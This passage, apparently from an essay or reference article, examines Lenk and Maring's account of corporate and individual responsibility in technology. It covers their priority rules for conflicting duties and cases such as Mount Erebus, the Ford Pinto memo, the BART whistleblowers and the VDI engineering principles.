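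French's best-known case does not seem to require a moral person either. In a paper that Mieg reprints, he discusses the Air New Zealand sightseeing flight that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica on 28 November 1979, killing all 257 people on board. Staff had changed the coordinates in the flight computer without telling the crew. The official inquiry blamed this mainly on the airline's administrative procedures, under which managers gave almost all instructions orally. French argued that the airline had not intended the crash and that its faulty procedures did not by themselves make it morally responsible. In his view, it became responsible when it knew of the faults and refused to correct them. This argument requires only that an organisation can learn of a fault and change its procedures, and Lenk's secondary bearer can do both. Lenk himself cites Mount Erebus as an example of corporate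 moral responsibility, so he and French disagree more about what a corporation is than about what it can be responsible for.

Lenk and Maring cite the case of Manville, an American firm that produced asbestos in the 1930s, against those who would reduce a company's responsibility to that of its members. Manville's management knew that asbestos was making workers ill and did not tell them. By the time the victims could sue, the board had changed completely. The new directors were not to blame, but Lenk and Maring suggest that the firm was still morally responsible to the victims. In the end, the firm had to stay in business and use its profits to compensate them and their families.

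The new directors may simply have had a role duty to pay the firm's debts, but that would not explain where the debt came from. According to Lenk and Maring, the law offered the workers no remedy at the time, so if the firm already owed them something, it owed it morally. The example is less convincing as evidence that a firm can be *guilty*, because the responsibility that outlasted the old board was a duty to compensate, which passes from one bearer to another more easily than other kinds.

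Lenk also worried that individuals would hide behind the organisation. He compared this with the excuse of concentration camp guards that they were only cogs in a machine. In his view, whenever an organisation does harm, some of its members are co-responsible, even if the organisation's responsibility is more than the sum of theirs.

### Computer systems

In 1984 the computer scientist Klaus Haefner wrote that individuals could no longer bear responsibility for complex information systems, because this responsibility now lay with the systems. Lenk objected that people would then escape responsibility by claiming that "the system did it". He devoted an article to the question in 1989. Later, he and Maring called it absurd to attribute moral responsibility to computers, which are not moral beings, or to information systems, which are not social beings. They accepted that liability rules for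 computer errors were feasible, but noted that insurance cannot bring an accident victim back to life.

This answer is hard to reconcile with their account of companies. If a firm can be responsible without being a person, and we hold it responsible in order to influence its conduct, one might say the same of a computer system that people can correct. The idea of secondary action gives a better reason for the distinction. A company's decision consists of its members' actions, such as voting, and public shame affects a company because its members and customers care about its reputation. A computer system has no members, only people who build and use it, and Lenk wanted to hold those people responsible in any case.

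In *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology*, Lenk and Maring list the programmer, the director of the computing centre, the entrepreneur and the politician as people who might be responsible, but do not choose between them. Their hypotheses suggest comparing what each person knew and could have changed. For example, a programmer may know of a fault that the director cannot see, while only the director can shut the system down. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, the comparison will not identify anyone as morally responsible, because Lenk accepted that nobody is morally responsible for what he could not have known. Strict liability may still entitle the victim to compensation.

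## Ranking responsibilities when they conflict

In his chapter for Mieg, Lenk gives the example of a company that orders one of its engineers to dump waste into the Rhine at night. He writes that such situations were still common in the last century. As an employee, the engineer has a role responsibility to follow instructions. But dumping the waste would harm people and wildlife downstream, so he also has a moral responsibility to refuse. Distinguishing these responsibilities explains the conflict but does not resolve it. Lenk and Maring therefore drew up *priority rules* that set out which responsibility or value normally comes first.

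Lenk and Maring present the rules in a fixed order but say that they hold only prima facie. They adapted the first four from *Persons, Rights, and Corporations* (1985) by Patricia Werhane, an American philosopher of business ethics. Under these four, one first weighs the basic rights of each person affected, then looks for a compromise that counts everyone's interests equally, then chooses the option that does the least damage, and only then compares benefits with possible harm. If the conflict still seems insoluble, a fifth rule calls for a fair compromise in which the parties share burdens and benefits about equally or in justifiable proportions.

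Lenk and Maring call basic rights "predistributive". People have these rights before anyone divides up advantages and burdens, so the rights cannot be traded. A company, for example, cannot treat a worker's right not to be poisoned as one of its costs.

Most of the later rules compare two things at a time. The table groups the main rankings and gives the limits Lenk and Maring place on them.

| Comes first | Gives way | Exception or limit |
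|---|---|---|
| basic rights | avoiding harm, and after that benefit | if equal rights conflict, seek a compromise |
| moral responsibility | role responsibility | holds "generally", not always |
| direct responsibility | responsibility for remote consequences | can change if the remote consequences are grave or lasting |
| personal responsibility | corporate responsibility | none stated |
| the common good | particular interests | in 2022, only non-moral interests |
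| safety | function and cost | the safe design should also be technically sensible and affordable |
| ecology | economic benefit | emergencies such as famine or epidemics |
| people and society | environment and other species | try to serve both |
| concrete humanity | abstract demands and universal principles | none stated |

Direct responsibility usually comes first because it is urgent. An engineer who sees a colleague caught in a machine should free him before finishing a report on next year's emissions. If the report were a warning that a leak would poison a town by evening, the report could come first.

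*Concrete humanity* is Lenk's principle that humane treatment of the people actually involved comes before abstract principles. Lenk and Maring mention a doctor in intensive care who must decide whether a treatment is still reasonable. The commandment not to kill and the rules of medical ethics apply, but the doctor must also ask what would be humane for this patient.

### From ten rules to twenty

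Lenk and Maring's *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology* has the shortest version of the list, with ten rules ending with the common good. The article is undated, but its latest references are from 1992. Lenk seems to have published at least some of the rules by 1992, because Lenk and Maring cited a book of his from that year when they wrote in 1996 that averting harm comes before increasing benefit.

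*Responsibility and Technology*, which appeared as a book chapter in 2001 and in a journal in 2002, has fifteen rules. The eleventh is a new rule on safety, which the earlier article had covered only in a quotation from the German technical standard DIN 31000. The other four new rules concern the environment, how it ranks against economic benefit and human needs, and concrete humanity.

Lenk's 2022 chapter has a list headed "Twenty Priority Rules", although it numbers only nineteen and ends with an unnumbered paragraph. The additions mainly concern the future. Planners should consider what later generations will need and would probably accept, preserve freedom of choice, and avoid using up resources. Lenk objects to burning ever more petroleum in engines, for instance, because later generations may need it to make chemicals.

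These additions are less useful than the earlier rules for settling conflicts. Lenk writes that the needs of future generations should have "very high priority", but he does not say over what. An official deciding whether to spend money on a hospital now or on flood defences for the next century would know that both matter but still not know which to choose.

### The Ford Pinto calculation

Lenk and Maring's 1996 essay discusses the Ford Pinto, a small American car whose fuel tank could tear open and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lenk and Maring print the following figures as the manufacturer's cost-benefit calculation for a safety improvement. The totals for each line are added here.

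| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | 200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Injuries avoided | 180 | 67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | 700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to improve | 11 million | 11 | $121.0 million |
| Trucks to improve | 1.5 million | 11 | $16.5 million |
| **All costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

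By this reckoning the improvement would cost $88 million more than it was worth. The priority rules lead to the opposite conclusion at the first step. The people who would burn have a right to life, and the $88 million is only a benefit to others, so the saving cannot justify their deaths. The third rule also favours the improvement if one chooses the option that does least damage, but the versions with ten and fifteen rules allow a choice between the least damage and the most utility. A manager could therefore try to cite the $88 million against the improvement at this step, although the fourth rule puts avoiding harm before utility. Lenk removed the reference to utility in 2022, which rules out this argument.

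Lenk and Maring condemn the calculation for disregarding the victims' rights, but they add that it was also bad business because it underestimated the number of accidents and injuries. The second criticism is weaker because it accepts the method, so someone who objects only to the count would have to approve of the decision whenever the count was right. If deaths and burned vehicles stayed the same, the improvement would have paid for itself only if there were about 1,500 injuries instead of 180.

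The historical record does not support their description of the calculation. According to WardsAuto, a trade publication, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz found that the memo concerned American vehicles in general, not the Pinto, and dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end crashes. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, who put a money value on human life. It did not compare a redesign with the cost of lawsuits. The figure of 12.5 million vehicles fits his account, since it is far too high for one model. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on legal and moral blame that relies heavily on Schwartz, puts the later recall of the Pinto and its sister model at about 1.4 million.

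Lenk, in *Einige Technik-Katastrophen im Lichte der Ingenieurethik* ("Some technological disasters in the light of engineering ethics"), repeats the calculation and says that Ford refused to fit an $11 plastic buffer because of it. If Schwartz is right, the memo cannot show this. Lenk also puts the number of dangerous small cars at almost twenty million and mentions some 9,000 deaths in four years. The death figure is far too high. Figures in *Polishing up the Pinto* give about seven fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos a year, and at that rate even twenty million cars would have had about 560 in four years.

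The calculation can still serve as a hypothetical case, but the correction makes it harder to judge. Regulators have to decide how much safety to require of every vehicle, and any standard they set will allow some deaths that a more expensive one would have prevented. Car design involves the same trade-off. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites a report that by the late 1970s people in subcompact cars died at twice the rate of those in full-sized ones. If the right to life ruled out every saving that leads to deaths, nobody could sell a small car. Schwartz also notes that California's highest court had encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's advantages against its dangers.

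Lenk and Maring offer an answer in passing when they distinguish a basic defect from degrees of safety. On this view, someone who buys a small car can accept that it protects her less than a large one, but not that its tank will burst in an ordinary collision. American regulators made a similar distinction when they found the Pinto's fuel system defective even though the car met federal standards.

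The accident statistics make the line harder to draw. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars a year, slightly fewer than the 7.3 for all small cars. Its overall death rate in 1975 and 1976 was also below the subcompact average. One analysis found that its rate of deaths in rear-end fires was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars, but Schwartz warned that the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no rear fuel tank. So the defect made one rare kind of accident worse in a car otherwise about as safe as its rivals.

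The tank probably seemed so indefensible because a cheap part could have protected it. In the recall, Ford agreed to fit a longer filler pipe, a new seal for the fuel cap and a plastic shield. But if a fault counts as a basic defect partly because the remedy is cheap, cost helps decide whether the first rule applies. Lenk and Maring would have to say either how bad a fault must be to count as a basic defect regardless of cost, or how much a manufacturer must spend before a remaining danger becomes a mere degree of safety.

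### The price of refusing

The case of the engineer at the Rhine is easier, at least in principle. Moral responsibility comes before his role responsibility, the common good before the company's interest in cheap disposal, and ecology before economic benefit. Dumping the waste is now also illegal. All of this favours refusing, but he may lose his job if he does, and the rules do not cover such personal consequences.

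Losing his job is also a moral matter if his children depend on his wages. His responsibility to them is direct, while the harm to people downstream is more remote, so the rule about direct responsibility might seem to support obeying. But the rule's exception applies here because poisoning a river can harm many people for a long time. He should refuse, though the answer would be less clear if the harm were slight and he had no chance of finding other work.

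Refusing to do a job may not be enough, since the company can give it to someone else. Lenk says engineers at Ford met their role responsibility but in a sense failed morally, because they neither kept criticising the Pinto's design nor told the public. A senior engineer said that anyone who kept raising the matter with the head of the company would have been fired at once. Lenk asks whether failing to act heroically is a moral failure, but leaves the question open.

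The other group worked for BART, the rapid transit system of the San Francisco Bay Area. Three engineers, Hjortsvang, Blankenzee and Bruder, warned their superiors that the automatic train control was unsafe and then approached the board. A board member told the press. BART dismissed the three without severance pay, and independent studies later confirmed their warnings. They sued but had to settle on poor terms because they needed money. They had weakened their case by hiding from managers that they had prompted the board member to act. Lenk regards the concealment as a technicality, though it is hard to reconcile with his praise of them for keeping to the proper channels. Six years later an association of electrical engineers gave each of them a certificate and $750.

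Lenk calls the three "martyrs" and argues that few people will act morally at work if they have to become martyrs to do so. Lenk and Maring describe a social trap in which people who follow a code of ethics often suffer for it, while those who secretly break it gain. They recommend legal support for employees who come under pressure. *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (2002), the ethical principles of the Association of German Engineers (VDI), likewise tells engineers to seek institutional help if they cannot resolve a conflict with their employer and, as a last resort, to consider alerting the public or refusing further work.

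These proposals address the problem better than another priority rule would. A rule could specify how much the Rhine engineer should sacrifice, but he would still bear the loss. Lenk and Maring hold that responsibility increases with power, which gives employers, legislators and professional associations the greater duty to reduce what engineers lose by refusing. Until they do, one can say that the engineer ought to refuse and still blame him less than the manager who gave the order.

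### Whether the rules fit together

Lenk and Maring give basic rights "absolute priority" in a list of rules that are supposed to hold only prima facie. Taken literally, this is contradictory because nothing can override an absolute priority. They probably mean that no amount of benefit outweighs a basic right, though another basic right may. This reading fits the second and fifth rules, which call for compromises, but it also means that the first rule cannot be used to choose between two people whose lives are at risk.

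The rule about the common good causes a different problem. Suppose a dam would supply a city with electricity but flood a village. In 2002 the rule put the common good before "all other" particular interests, which seems to include the villagers' interest in keeping their homes. Their claim is then protected only if it counts as a basic right under the first rule. Lenk's 2022 list limits the rule to "non-moral" interests. The villagers' well-being is a moral matter, so the rule no longer counts against them, although it still applies to a landowner who only wants a better price. The change is an improvement, but the text introducing the list still puts the public good before individual interests without this limit.

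Concrete humanity is the hardest rule to rank. It comes last of the fifteen rules and fifteenth in the 2022 list, yet it takes precedence over universal principles, which surely include basic rights. The list therefore cannot be in order of importance throughout. In the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, Lenk gives a narrower version, in which concrete humanity overrides partial and non-moral responsibilities. This version is easier to defend but adds little, since moral responsibility already comes before role responsibility.

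The wider version could justify almost anything. The manager at the Rhine might say that humanity towards his workers, whose jobs depend on the plant, matters more than an abstract rule about rivers. Lenk could reply that the people who drink the water are just as real, but the principle gives special weight to the people in front of the manager, who are his workers. The principle works better as a warning against applying rules mechanically, as in the case of the doctor, than as a rule that outranks the others.

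The list also includes a rule to choose the least damage, but it doesn't explain how to compare different kinds of damage. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Vorrangregeln*, a worksheet for ethics teachers in Baden-Württemberg, proposes preferring a harm that is brief, reversible, unlikely or limited to a few people. These criteria can also conflict, for instance when one option would certainly injure three people slightly and another might kill one. The worksheet also refers teachers to a textbook list that the philosopher Christoph Hubig modelled on Lenk's.

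Lenk and Maring did not claim to have a complete method. They wrote that the rules could help to solve conflicts, "or at least" to sort and assess them, and that "much work remains to be done". They thought ready-made solutions were impossible and wanted guidelines between general principles and decisions about single cases. This is a reasonable defence of a rule with exceptions. It is less convincing where two rules lead to opposite decisions, because someone who must decide about the dam needs to know which to follow.

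### The German engineers' ranking

The VDI's principles of 2002 contain a shorter ranking that closely resembles Lenk and Maring's. When values conflict, engineers should put the needs of people before any rights of nature, human rights before utility, public welfare before private interests, and sufficient safety before function and cost. The preface credits the association's philosophers and experts from other fields, without naming them. The principles also included a duty to preserve the freedom of future generations two decades before Lenk's 2022 list, so Lenk and the VDI may have influenced each other.

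The September 2021 revision of VDI's *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* keeps most of this ranking and calls it universally recognised. But it no longer puts people before nature. It places environmental protection beside human rights and ranks both above utility. Lenk still put people first in 2022. If a dam would provide clean water for a poor region but destroy the habitat of a rare fish, his rules favour the people when no compromise is possible. If clean water is a human right, the revised principles do not settle the case, because they do not rank human rights against environmental protection. If the dam would only make electricity cheaper, the revised principles would favour protecting the fish.

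Both versions of the principles add that nobody can set the criteria for these values dogmatically, and that engineers and the public must work them out in discussion. Such discussion is needed even when hardly anyone disputes the ranking. Ford's critics and defenders could agree that sufficient safety comes before cost and still disagree about whether the Pinto was safe enough.
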